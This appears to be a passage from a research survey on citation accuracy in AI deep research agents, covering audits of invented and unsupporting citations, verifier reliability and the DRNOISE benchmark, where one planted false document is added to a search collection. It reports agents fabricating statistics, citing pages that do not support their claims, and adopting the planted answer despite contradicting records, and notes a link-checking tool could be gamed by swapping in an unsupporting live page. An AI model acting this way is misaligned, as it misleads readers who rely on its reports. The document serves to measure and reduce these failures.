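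The results of the depth experiment fit poorly with those of the main test. In the main test, the strong models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, yet GPT-5.4's support was 47.7 percent, at least ten points higher than in the depth experiment at any limit of 70 calls or more. Opus 4.6's support was 54.2 percent in the main test, lower than at every depth tested. Something other than the number of calls evidently affects these scores.

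The best evidence for the overload account comes from Hirsch and colleagues, who found mistakes in 3.8 percent of the snippets that one of their three systems copied from single pages. When the same system summarized all the pages that a search returned, 62.0 percent of the sampled sentences contained mistakes. They did not vary the amount of searching, but their result suggests that facts get separated from their sources when a system combines pages. If so, an agent could search widely without much harm as long as it took notes on one page at a time.

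### Real papers that do not support the claim

Medical papers and clinical trials have official record numbers that a program can look up, which makes citations to them easier to audit. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave agents unsolved biomedical questions and ten tools for searching databases such as PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The citation audit covered three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Of the 4,863 record numbers they cited, about 35 (0.7 percent) did not exist.

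A language model then read the title and abstract of each real record and decided whether it supported the claim. It rejected 15.9 percent of the records, and a second judge from a different developer rejected 10.6 percent. In one case, an agent reported that a vaccine's efficacy remained about 91 percent but cited record 34407296, an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, and the agent had named the correct trial in its text.

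These agents scored far better than the ones Onweller and colleagues tested, mostly because the two studies treated partial support differently. Jeong's 15.9 percent includes only papers that gave no support at all. The first judge rated another 46.7 percent of citations as partially supported, which leaves 37.4 percent with full support. The second judge rated 28.1 percent as partially supported and about 61 percent as fully supported. Both figures for full support are close to what Onweller and colleagues found with their yes-or-no check. When Jeong had 25 of the partial cases judged again under a strict rule, 10 failed.

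The pooled rate also depends on how many citations each model supplied. DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72 percent of them and had the lowest failure rate, 13.1 percent. The rate was 20.2 percent for Qwen3.6 and 56.7 percent for GLM-5.1, which supplied only 97 citations. Giving each model equal weight would raise the overall rate to 30 percent. Checking citations against abstracts alone seems to have made little difference, since 16.1 percent of the 149 citations checked against the full papers were unsupported.

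These bad citations are hard to spot because they often appear alongside good ones. Among answers that contained an unsupporting citation but passed a test for citing real evidence, 73 percent also contained a citation that did support its claim. A reader who checked one link at random could easily miss the problem. Model-written reference answers are also unreliable as a standard. Jeong generated a set while building the benchmark, and although nearly all the papers cited were real, about 74 percent did not support the claims.

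### Why the rates of invented links differ

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (April 2026), reports much worse results on whether cited sources exist. The researchers tested 23,269 web addresses from ten older systems, using reports that Du and colleagues had collected for DeepResearch Bench. Depending on the system, 5.4 to 18.5 percent of addresses failed, and 3.0 to 13.3 percent both failed and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, which the researchers treat as a sign that the system invented the address.

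| Audit | What the auditors looked up | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong | Record numbers in medical databases, three open-weight models | 0.7% overall |
| Onweller and colleagues | Web pages, 11 proprietary models | 0 to 5.9% by model |
| Rao and colleagues | Web addresses, ten older systems | 5.4 to 18.5% by system |

The low rate of non-existent citations in medicine is partly due to PubMed numbering its records in sequence, so a wrong number usually belongs to some other real paper. An invented web address normally leads nowhere, but an invented PubMed number would probably pass the existence test and later be counted as a paper that does not support the claim. The vaccine citation could have arisen this way. Clinical trial numbers have many more gaps, so invented ones are easier to catch. GLM-5.1 was the only one of the three models with many non-existent citations (about 15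 percent of its own), and most of those it invented were trial numbers.

Differences between models cannot explain the whole gap between the two web audits, because both included Claude Sonnet 4.5. Onweller and colleagues found that 1.1 percent of the model's links failed, while Rao and colleagues found that 9.4 percent failed in a separate test on expert-written questions from 32 fields. Onweller and colleagues should have found the higher rate, because they count a page that blocks robots as a failure and Rao and colleagues do not.

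The way a program requests a page probably matters more. Onweller and colleagues loaded pages with software that can run the pages' scripts, while Rao and colleagues sent quick automated requests, dozens at a time. When Rao and colleagues later reopened 65 addresses that had given connection errors in a real browser, about half were live. Jeong had the same problem. The first pass counted temporary refusals from busy servers as missing records, which overstated how common invented citations were by more than tenfold.

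The two studies may also have counted different things. In the expert-question test, Rao and colleagues took URLs from the search data that accompanied each answer, which can include pages the answer never cited. Their main test used reports that Du and colleagues produced in the spring of 2025, about a year before the study of their links appeared, so some of the linked pages will have disappeared.

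Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than ordinary models with web search, at 10.7 percent against 4.8 percent. The difference comes from one product, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, which supplied 73 percent of the addresses in the deep research group and invented 13.3 percent of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 percent, less than the average for ordinary models with web search.

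Dead links are easy to repair. The same researchers had three models correct their own citations on 435 questions, using a tool that tests an address and looks for an archived copy. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, often proposed the same bad addresses again after the tool had flagged them. Because the tool tests only the address, a model could pass the test by replacing a dead link with a live page that does not support the claim.

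### Citing often and citing accurately

All these rates describe the citations that an agent chose to make. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, also measured how often agents cite at all. Their attribution score $A$ is the share of checkable claims that carry a citation, and their faithfulness score $F$ is the share of cited claims that the source supports. They combine the two with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low:

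$$\text{Citation integrity}=\frac{2AF}{A+F}.$$

In one test, three open-source agents answered 231 questions from three benchmarks. LangChain Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, cited a source for roughly 75 to 80 percent of its claims, but the source supported the claim only about 10 to 20 percent of the time. Smolagents Open Deep Research, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research cited sources for only about 5 to 15 percent of their claims. When they cited a source, it supported the claim about 35 to 55 percent of the time. Tongyi produced no citations on two of the three benchmarks.

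This contrast is lost in the combined score. An agent that cites 80 percent of its claims with 15 percent faithfulness scores 25 out of 100, and one that cites 10 percent of its claims with 45 percent faithfulness scores 16. The first agent has confirmed support for more of its claims, 12 percent against 4.5 percent, but about six in seven of its citations don't support the claims they are attached to. It needs to check its citations, whereas the second agent needs to add more.

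Frequent citation did not reliably indicate accuracy either. Ben Avraham and colleagues searched for outside evidence on each claim, regardless of what the report cited for it. LangChain's agent cited the most but had the lowest factuality score, 44.6, while Smolagents had the highest, 58.2. The agents ran on different models, so the extra citations may not have caused the lower score.

### Which stage introduces the error

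A bad citation in the final report may have started in a search summary, in the notes or in the writing. To find the stage, Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with the input it received, and they don't attribute an error to an agent that only repeated it from its input. They trace each faulty sentence back from the agent that wrote it, through the agents that supplied the text, until they find one that introduced an error or reach the original page.

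They applied this to 20 questions and the three highest-ranked open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. Citation recall here covers only sentences that need a citation. The orchestrator is the agent that assembles the report.

| System | Citation recall | Where the report's errors arose | Share that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, note-taking researcher 14.8% | About 31% |
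| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, chapter writer 47.4% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8 percent of the sentences sampled from its notes, and the orchestrator in 30.9 percent of its own. Yet most errors in the final report are attributed to the orchestrator. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. Another is that the method traces each error backwards from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake. The 84.7 percent attributed to the orchestrator therefore measures how often the last stage made a mistake, and some of those sentences may already have been wrong when they reached it.

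Different kinds of error need different fixes. MS-Agent sometimes cited a note's internal number instead of the source, which a programmer could fix without changing the model. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator tended to invent a precise statistic and attach it to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, while the orchestrators of the other two systems used much stronger models. Its reports still received RACE scores for quality comparable to MS-Agent's, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not have known that 93 percent of the sentences needing support lacked it.

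In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through the whole run, including the intermediate summaries that some products display while they work. They chose 75 of the 100 questions in their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, because two other agents had made many errors on them, and altered the other 25 so that no answer exists. The error rates are therefore higher than ordinary use would produce. They call a claim fabricated if nothing the agent retrieved supports it, and misattributed if the cited page does not support it but another retrieved page does.

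| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |

Depending on the agent, between a third and two thirds of the unsupported claims were misattributed, meaning the agent had found the evidence but cited the wrong page. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a similar pattern in papers that AI agents write about their own experiments. The typical error there is a real result reported for the wrong item, so finding a number in the agent's files does not show that the claim is correct.

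Zhan and colleagues also looked for errors that led to further errors. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 percent of the errors that started such chains came in the first third of the run. This and the finding that most errors arise in the final writing can both be true, because Zhan and colleagues trace a chain back to its earliest error, while Hirsch and colleagues stop at the latest. The chains are tentative, because the evaluators link two errors when the later one follows logically from the earlier, which does not prove that one caused the other. Direct damage to planning was rare, with only 0.2 to 1.8 percent of planned steps resting on an earlier false claim.

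Agents also neglected good evidence. They drew mostly on pages found early, even when pages from later searches were more relevant. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages and found that, among highly relevant groups, agents ignored 84 percent of the small ones and 74 percent of the large ones. In the Tarn Street case, an agent with this habit would be more likely to overlook a cost that appears only in the audit than a date that several newspapers repeat.

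Changes late in the process can help even when errors begin earlier. Hirsch and colleagues tested two such changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Replacing the researcher's notes with snippets copied from the cited pages raised citation recall from 64.5 to 69.7 percent and citation precision from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised them to 69.6 and 91.0 percent. Report quality did not change noticeably. The gains in recall are uncertain, however, because each recall average has a standard error of three to four points. *Wyvern*, a system for writing illustrated reports, revises its claims after drafting. According to *Wyvern* (2026), this step raised citation recall from 60.9 to 73.8 percent.

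## How reliable the automatic checker is

Most of the failure rates in these audits depend on a verifier's verdicts, and a different verifier would have produced different rates. Goo and colleagues measured this in July 2026. They had four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families answer questions about scientific papers, using two published research systems (OpenScholar and PaperQA2) and a bare set-up without either. Five verifiers then judged the same citations, and the share they rejected as unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 percent.

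Part of that range comes from differences between the set-ups. The 3 percent is the most lenient verifier's figure for the bare set-up, while the strictest verifier's figures run from 14 to 18 percent. But on the same outputs, the strictest verifier rejected three to six times as many citations as the most lenient.

### Which citations the verifiers reject

Goo and colleagues compared three of the verifiers on 300 citations. AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations, rejected 13 of them. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, rejected 20. DeBERTa-NLI, a model trained to decide whether one text implies another, rejected 53.

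Overall agreement looks high because most citations passed with all three. AttrScore and GPT-4o, for example, gave the same verdict on 92 percent of citations. To find out whether two verifiers flag the same citations, Goo and colleagues use negative-specific agreement. If the verifiers flag $f_1$ and $f_2$ citations, and $b$ of these are the same, it is

$$\frac{2b}{f_1+f_2}.$$

AttrScore and GPT-4o shared only 5 flags, giving an agreement score of 10/33, or 0.30. The other two pairs scored 0.27 and 0.30. All three pairs agreed more on which citations are supported, with scores between 0.90 and 0.96.

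AttrScore and DeBERTa differ mainly in strictness. DeBERTa flagged 9 of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, but it also flagged so many others that the agreement between the two models could not have exceeded 0.39. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations, but mostly different ones. A developer who repaired every citation AttrScore flagged would miss 15 of the 20 that GPT-4o flagged. AttrScore and GPT-4o share only five flags, so the estimate of their agreement is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.50.

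### How a verifier's errors change the reported rate

Goo and colleagues also tested all five verifiers on 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages from the SciFact dataset. A verifier's recall is the share of supported claims it passes, and its specificity is the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

| Verifier | Recall | Specificity | Expected rejections if 5% are truly unsupported | Actual rejections among 300 agent citations |
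|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 12% | 4.3% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | 52% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 56% | 6.7% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 0.30 | 0.96 | 71% | not reported |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 76% | 17.7% |

The expected rejections follow from the error rates. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported. AttrScore, with a recall of 0.90, wrongly rejects 95 of the 950 supported ones. With a specificity of 0.54, it correctly rejects 27 of the 50 unsupported ones. That makes 122 rejections, or 12 percent, and most of them are mistakes. In general, if $u$ is the true unsupported rate, $r$ the recall and $s$ the specificity, the apparent rate is

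$$a=(1-r)(1-u)+su.$$

For GPT-4o, with $r=0.46$ and $s=0.92$, the same true rate of 5 percent unsupported citations would be measured as 56 percent. Nearly all of the increase comes from supported citations that the checker wrongly rejects, because supported citations far outnumber unsupported ones.

A strict verifier isn't necessarily better at telling good citations from bad. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa also give graded scores, and in all three a randomly chosen supported claim outscored a randomly chosen unsupported one about 87 to 90 percent of the time. The verifiers differ mainly in how high a score they require to count a claim as supported.

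The last two columns of the table are inconsistent with each other. If GPT-4o's recall on the agents' citations were 0.46, it would reject 54 percent of them even if all were supported, but it rejected only 6.7 percent. If 5 percent were truly unsupported, its recall on these citations must have been at least 93 percent. Goo and colleagues attribute much of the strict verifiers' high rates to the low recall they found on SciFact. False rejections probably explain part of the difference, but the SciFact figures cannot show how much. Agents may stay closer to the wording of their sources than the SciFact claims do, which would make their citations easier to confirm.

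The formula can also run backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting a judge's raw score with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For unsupported citations it becomes

$$u=\frac{a-(1-r)}{r+s-1}.$$

With GPT-4o's SciFact error rates and its 6.7 percent rejection rate, this correction gives a true unsupported rate of about −125 percent. As Lee and colleagues point out, the correction is valid only if the verifier makes errors at the same rates on both datasets. The error rates plainly differ here. Small errors in measuring recall also matter. In the AttrScore example, measuring recall as 0.93 instead of 0.90 would correct the 12 percent to 11 percent instead of 5 percent.

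A verifier's error rates can also differ between agents. Suppose agent A writes terse paraphrases, and the verifier passes 80 percent of its supported claims. Agent B copies its sources' wording, and the verifier passes 95 percent. Specificity is 0.90 for both, and 5 percent of A's citations and 10 percent of B's are unsupported. The verifier will then flag 23.5 percent of A's citations as unsupported and 13.5 percent of B's, so A will look worse than B even though its true rate is half as high.

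Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal of this kind in a test on exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's $r+s-1$ was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can then put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting $r+s-1$ separately for each model.

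Checks on whether a reference exists have the same problem. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification agreed with blind human labels on only 46 percent of a sample. One verification step, which accepted references as real without further review, had passed validation on earlier data but failed on the new collection.

### Newer verifiers and whole reports

GPT-4o is an old model, so its errors may not be representative of current verifiers. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. They planted errors in about 60 percent of the cited claims in a long report covering 25 topics, then had each model judge 624 citations. The models rejected roughly 86 percent of the subtlest edits, such as crediting a finding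 to the wrong person, and nearly all of the cruder ones. But they also rejected between 18 and 47 percent of the citations that were supported according to the final labels. Price did not predict accuracy, although the most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

Those labels may not be fully reliable. Six models proposed them and a person reviewed them, but two of the six were also among the eight models being tested. The labels count only 18.4 percent of citations as supported, although about 40 percent of the claims contained no planted error, so either many of the original citations were bad or the labels are strict.

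Three of the eight models, including GPT-5.4-mini, passed more citations in total than were labeled as supported, although every model also rejected some citations with that label. An evaluator therefore can't assume that modern verifiers are too strict or too lenient without checking them on the reports in question.

A majority vote doesn't remove errors that the verifiers share. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can detect invented references, had three models vote on 132 references. The majority was right on 97.5 percent of the 80 invented references but only 32.7 percent of the 52 real ones. Those 52 were hard cases, because an earlier round of labelling had wrongly marked them as invented, but the three-model vote would still have repeated most of those errors.

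Judges find errors less reliably when they have to score a whole report or run at once. In *Time to REFLECT*, Leyao Wang, Yanan He and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in each of 472 research runs or reports and asked judges to score the original and the damaged version separately. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher, so a tie counted as a failure. The best judge for each type of error succeeded on 45.7 percent of reasoning errors (GPT-OSS-120B), 54.5 percent of tool-use errors and 47.5 percent of errors in reports (both GPT-5.3-codex). A judge that gives coarse scores will often give both versions the same score when the change is small, so a success rate below 50 percent does not mean it did worse than guessing.

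Results improved when judges scored individual steps or passages. With a scoring guide, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on reports rose from 32.5 to 56.9 percent, and GPT-5.4's from 38.0 to 55.3 percent. Newer models have since replaced both. But *Time to REFLECT* found that judges spotted some faults, such as a report drifting off the question, more easily in the full text. Checking a citation requires only one claim and one page, so the results support checking each pair separately.

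### Partial support

Verifiers have particular trouble with sources that support only part of a claim. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested seven automatic metrics on 12,681 statement-citation pairs from the 2023 human audit of Bing Chat and its competitors. People had labelled 6,616 pairs as full support, 1,445 as partial and 4,620 as none. AutoAIS, a large entailment model, performed best overall. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 92.7 at separating full support from none, 82.3 at separating full from partial, and 74.2 at separating partial from none.

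Those metrics are now old, but it's still unclear how reliable later verifiers are. Jeong used two models to judge the same medical citations, and their counts of citations with only partial support differed widely. Leung and colleagues asked their models to answer 0 or 1, but at least one model answered 0.5 in 29 percent of the contested cases.

Benchmarks also score partial support differently. The annual TREC evaluation, run by the US standards agency NIST, gives it half credit (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026). ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark studied in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), counts a partly supporting source as a success for citation precision, but counts the claim as a failure for citation recall unless its sources together support it fully. On that benchmark, a verifier that moves borderline cases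 from "full" to "partial" would therefore lower an agent's recall and leave its precision unchanged.

### A guaranteed catch rate

Since every verifier makes mistakes, Goo and colleagues propose a "conformal guard" to limit how many unsupported citations are accepted. It works with any verifier that gives graded scores, where a higher score means that support is more likely, and it requires $n$ citations that people have labelled as unsupported.

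The verifier scores these $n$ citations, and the evaluator sorts the scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(n)}$. The evaluator then chooses $\alpha$, the share of unsupported citations that it is acceptable to miss. The threshold is

$$\tau=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

and the guard flags every new citation that scores $\tau$ or less. With $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.10$, $k$ is $100\times0.9=90$, so the threshold is the 90th-lowest score.

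This works because a new unsupported citation, if it is no different in kind from the 99, is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when its score is added to theirs. Its score is at or below the threshold whenever it takes one of the 90 lowest ranks, so the guard catches it with a probability of at least 90 percent. The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new citation and matters most when labels are scarce. With 25 labelled citations and a target of 90 percent, the formula's threshold caught 92 percent of unsupported citations, while a simple 90th percentile caught only 85 percent. With fewer than nine labelled citations, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the evaluator can guarantee 90 percent only by flagging every citation.

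The guarantee applies to the catch rate averaged over possible sets of labelled citations, so the rate can be lower with an unlucky set. It does not limit false alarms, because supported citations are not used to set the threshold. A verifier that gave random scores would still meet the guarantee by flagging about 90 percent of all citations, supported or not. The guard also does not check conclusions, so it would probably let through a report that cites the trade magazine for the false Tarn Street saving.

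The proof also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new unsupported citations and the labelled ones behave like draws from the same pool, in no particular order. Goo and colleagues show that the guard can fall far short of its target when this assumption doesn't hold. They set the threshold with QASA, a set of questions about research papers, using irrelevant passages from the same paper as the unsupported citations. These were easy to reject, with an average verifier score of 0.20. With the threshold set to catch 90 percent of them, the guard flagged only about 3 percent of OpenScholar's citations and 6 percent of PaperQA2's. On 71 SciFact pairs whose passages are on topic but contradict the claim, the guard caught only 37 percent at the same threshold. Catching 90 percent of those would require a much higher threshold, at which the guard would flag about 46 percent of the agents' citations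 for review.

Their remedy is to set the threshold again using about 200 labelled citations from the system in use. They suggest labelling flagged citations. If taken literally, this would undermine the guarantee, because the unsupported citations that the old threshold missed would never enter the sample. A random sample avoids this problem but requires more labelling. If 5 percent of citations are unsupported, finding 99 of them means labelling about 2,000.

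Before flagging a citation, the guard looks for another retrieved passage that supports the claim. BM25, a standard word-matching search method, proposes a passage, and the verifier checks it. BM25 ranked the right passage first for 69 percent of the QASA questions. But most of the flagged claims in the agents' real answers were not supported by any available passage, so citing a different passage would not have helped.

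### Errors in the human labels

Recall, specificity and the guard's threshold all depend on human labels, which can also be wrong. *DeepFact* asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims from reports on questions in their own fields. These included 143 hidden test claims with known answers, about 80 percent of them unsupported. The specialists judged 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. They would have scored about 80 percent by always answering "unsupported", so they seem to have accepted many of the unsupported claims.

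The researchers then had an AI agent submit its evidence whenever it disagreed with a label, and the specialist decided whose case was stronger. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4 percent after one round of these audits, 85.3 percent after two and 90.9 percent after three, with a stronger agent in each round. In the first round, correct agents led specialists to fix their labels on 22.4 percent of the claims, and wrong agents misled them on 2.8 percent. On another 11.2 percent, the specialist and the agent were both wrong, and none of those labels improved because an audit can correct only the errors that an agent notices.

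*DeepFact* tests whether claims are true in light of the wider literature, which is harder than comparing a claim with one page, so labels for citation faithfulness are probably more accurate than 60.8 percent. But it also found faulty or ambiguous labels in SciFact, the dataset on which Goo and colleagues tested their verifiers. *DeepFact*'s own verifier agreed with 84.6 percent of the SciFact labels, and its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7 percent after the researchers examined the disagreements and set aside those caused by bad labels. They didn't check the labels the verifier agreed with, so their review could only raise the estimate. Even so, some of the errors counted against Goo and colleagues' verifiers are probably errors in the labels, though not nearly enough to explain a recall of 0.25.

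### What a benchmark needs to disclose

A reader can compare unsupported-citation rates from two benchmarks only if both disclose how their verifier works and how often it is wrong. Besides the rules for extracting claims and counting dead links, they should publish:

- the exact version of the verifier, its prompt and any score threshold;
- how much of each source the verifier read, because reading only the beginning raised the apparent unsupported rate severalfold in Goo and colleagues' experience;
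- how partial support and uncertain cases count;
- the verifier's recall and specificity for each agent, measured on a random sample of that agent's own citations, with the number of human labels behind each figure;
- how people produced those labels, including whether they saw a model's verdict first.

The last item matters because a suggested answer can sway the labeller. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) had human judges label from scratch in one condition and with GPT-4o's label visible in the other. Only the labels made from scratch give an independent test of the model.

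Using the same verifier for every agent removes one source of variation, but as the example of agents A and B shows, the comparison is still unfair if one agent's writing is harder for the verifier to judge. If a benchmark also saves the claims, page texts and individual verdicts, anyone can later run a new verifier on old reports and compare an agent from 2025 with a current one under the same rules.

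## Short-answer tests that add one false document

Citation checks don't test whether the sources are accurate, so a report can pass all of them and still be wrong. To measure how often a false source misleads an agent, researchers need tasks for which they know the right answer, know that the agent could have worked it out, and know which document is false. Researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University and the University of Science and Technology of China wrote 100 such tasks for *DRNOISE* (July 2026) and ran each one under two conditions. In the clean condition, the agent searches a collection with enough records to work out the answer. The noisy condition keeps the same question and records but adds one document that states a different answer outright.

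### The supplier task

In one question, the agent must name the supplier whose safety certificate was valid on 31 March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on time. No document states the answer, Brindle Components, so the agent has to work it out from several records. A vendor directory gives Brindle the code V-73 and a rival, Orison Fabrication, the code V-18. Other records list when certifications expire and when each shipment was due and arrived. A second chain of records leads to the same answer through accounts-payable codes (AC-204 for Brindle, AC-771 for Orison) and a gate log of whether shipments arrived on time.

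In the noisy condition, the collection also includes a short article from ProcurementPulse, an invented trade publication. The article names Orison as the supplier that met both criteria. It repeats the question almost word for word, so a search for the question will probably find it. The records that contradict the article consist mostly of codes, dates and times.

If $B$ is a background collection of other documents, $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the two chains of records and $F$ is the false document, the agent searches

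$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}=B\cup E_A\cup E_B,\qquad \mathcal{D}_{\text{noisy}}=\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}\cup\{F\}.$$

The 100 tasks fall into ten equal families, including choosing a supplier or a date, answering yes or no, ranking three candidates and adding up costs. The researchers wrote 1,650 records, about 16 per task, and 100 false documents. The background documents come from BrowseComp-Plus, an existing search benchmark.

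### What makes a task valid

There must be only one right answer, and both chains must lead to it. The false document must give a different answer, leave out the right one, and conflict with the records about the same companies, dates and conditions. An article praising Orison's deliveries in April would not qualify, because records for March could not refute it.

The records also have to be complete enough to settle the question. Write $t_0$ for 31 March 2024 and $S(v)$ for the full set of supplier $v$'s March shipments. The supplier qualifies if

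$$P(v)=\text{Cert}(v,t_0)\ \wedge\ |S(v)|=3\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{x\in S(v)}\text{OnTime}(x),$$

that is, if it was certified on the day, had exactly three shipments and delivered every one on time. Three punctual deliveries prove nothing if there might have been a fourth, so the task has to establish how many shipments there were and which suppliers are candidates. Refuting the article takes much less, since one late shipment or one lapsed certificate rules out Orison.

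The two chains give the agent a second route to the answer if it misses a record on the first. They are not independent evidence the way two newspapers might be, because the same people wrote them to agree.

### Clean accuracy, noisy accuracy and conditional deference

A program standardizes details such as capitalization and date formats, then compares the agent's final answer with the correct answer and the planted one. This grading needs no language model, so it avoids the verifier errors that complicate citation scores.

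Let $C$ be the set of tasks the agent solves in the clean condition, $N$ the set it solves in the noisy condition, and $D$ the set on which it gives the planted answer in the noisy condition. With $n=100$ tasks,

$$\text{Clean accuracy}=\frac{|C|}{n},\qquad \text{Noisy accuracy}=\frac{|N|}{n},\qquad \text{Conditional deference}=\frac{|C\cap D|}{|C|}.$$

In one pair of runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks in the clean condition. In the noisy condition, it switched to the planted answer on 68 of those tasks, stayed right on 12 and made some other mistake on one. Its conditional deference was 68/81, or 84 percent. It also gave the planted answer on all 19 tasks it had failed in the clean condition, but conditional deference excludes these because the agent had not shown it could solve them.

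The measure is useful because an agent's output varies from run to run, and an agent that fails a task the second time by chance would seldom give exactly the planted answer. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since any wrong answer there is the planted one. GPT-5.4 solved all ten of these in the clean condition and four in the noisy one, so they account for at most six of its 68 switches. It therefore switched to the planted answer on at least 62 (87 percent) of the 71 other tasks it had solved in the clean condition.

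### Results for five models

All five models ran in the same simple agent, with a single search tool that returned up to 512 tokens from each of the five best-matching documents. The agent could make up to 100 tool calls. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Drop in points | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 70.3 | 72.6 |
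| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 87.7 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 81.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 66.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 61.3 |

Adding one false document lowered the four stronger models' accuracy by between 66 and 88 points. Accuracy on the clean tasks was a poor predictor of how well a model resisted the false document. MiMo and GPT-5.4 solved nearly the same share of clean tasks, but with the false document added, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 16% and MiMo's to 1%.

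Qwen3-32B solves only 13 percent of tasks without the false document, so its accuracy cannot drop by more than 13 points. Its drop is by far the smallest, and its noisy accuracy is higher than that of DeepSeek or MiMo, but these results are poor evidence of robustness because it lost more than half of its original accuracy. Its conditional deference of 61.3 percent is also the lowest in the table, but that rate is based on only about 13 tasks per run. For a single run of that size, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 36 to 82 percent, which includes the rates for Gemini and GPT-5.4. The few tasks that a weak model solves may also be unusually easy, or yes-or-no questions that it guessed correctly.

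Scores fell on every kind of task in the noisy condition. In single runs, each of the four stronger models solved at least eight of the ten name-lookup tasks in the clean condition and none in the noisy one. The same was true of tasks that required selecting a set of items. In the noisy condition, the models did best at ranking three candidates. Gemini solved seven of the ten ranking tasks and GPT-5.4 solved five, but DeepSeek and MiMo solved none.

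### What GPT-5.4 found and what it did with it

The researchers examined the 81-task GPT-5.4 run more closely and found that in all 100 noisy runs, the agent's searches returned both the false document and at least one true record. But the agent searched less, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete chain of records on only 16 tasks instead of 45.

On many tasks, the agent probably sees an answer and stops checking, but two results complicate this explanation. In the clean condition, it solved 81 tasks but completed a chain on only 45, so at least 36 of its correct answers came without a complete chain, perhaps from pieces of both chains. An incomplete chain therefore does not prove that the agent had too little evidence. In the noisy condition, at least 10 of the 16 runs with a complete chain still ended in the planted answer, even though the agent had the evidence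 for the correct one.

Three runs that the researchers read in full show the difference:

- In a task about a code name, the agent stopped after two searches. The records it had seen were compatible with both the right answer and the planted one.
- In a task about a company branch that needed working battery storage, a record showed that the planted branch's battery was under maintenance. The agent named that branch anyway.
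- In another supplier task, the agent had found records showing that Palisade Coatings met every condition and that the planted supplier, Rook Machining, had delivered a shipment 36 minutes late. The late delivery turned up again two searches later. The agent answered Rook Machining, after nine searches, compared with five in the clean run.

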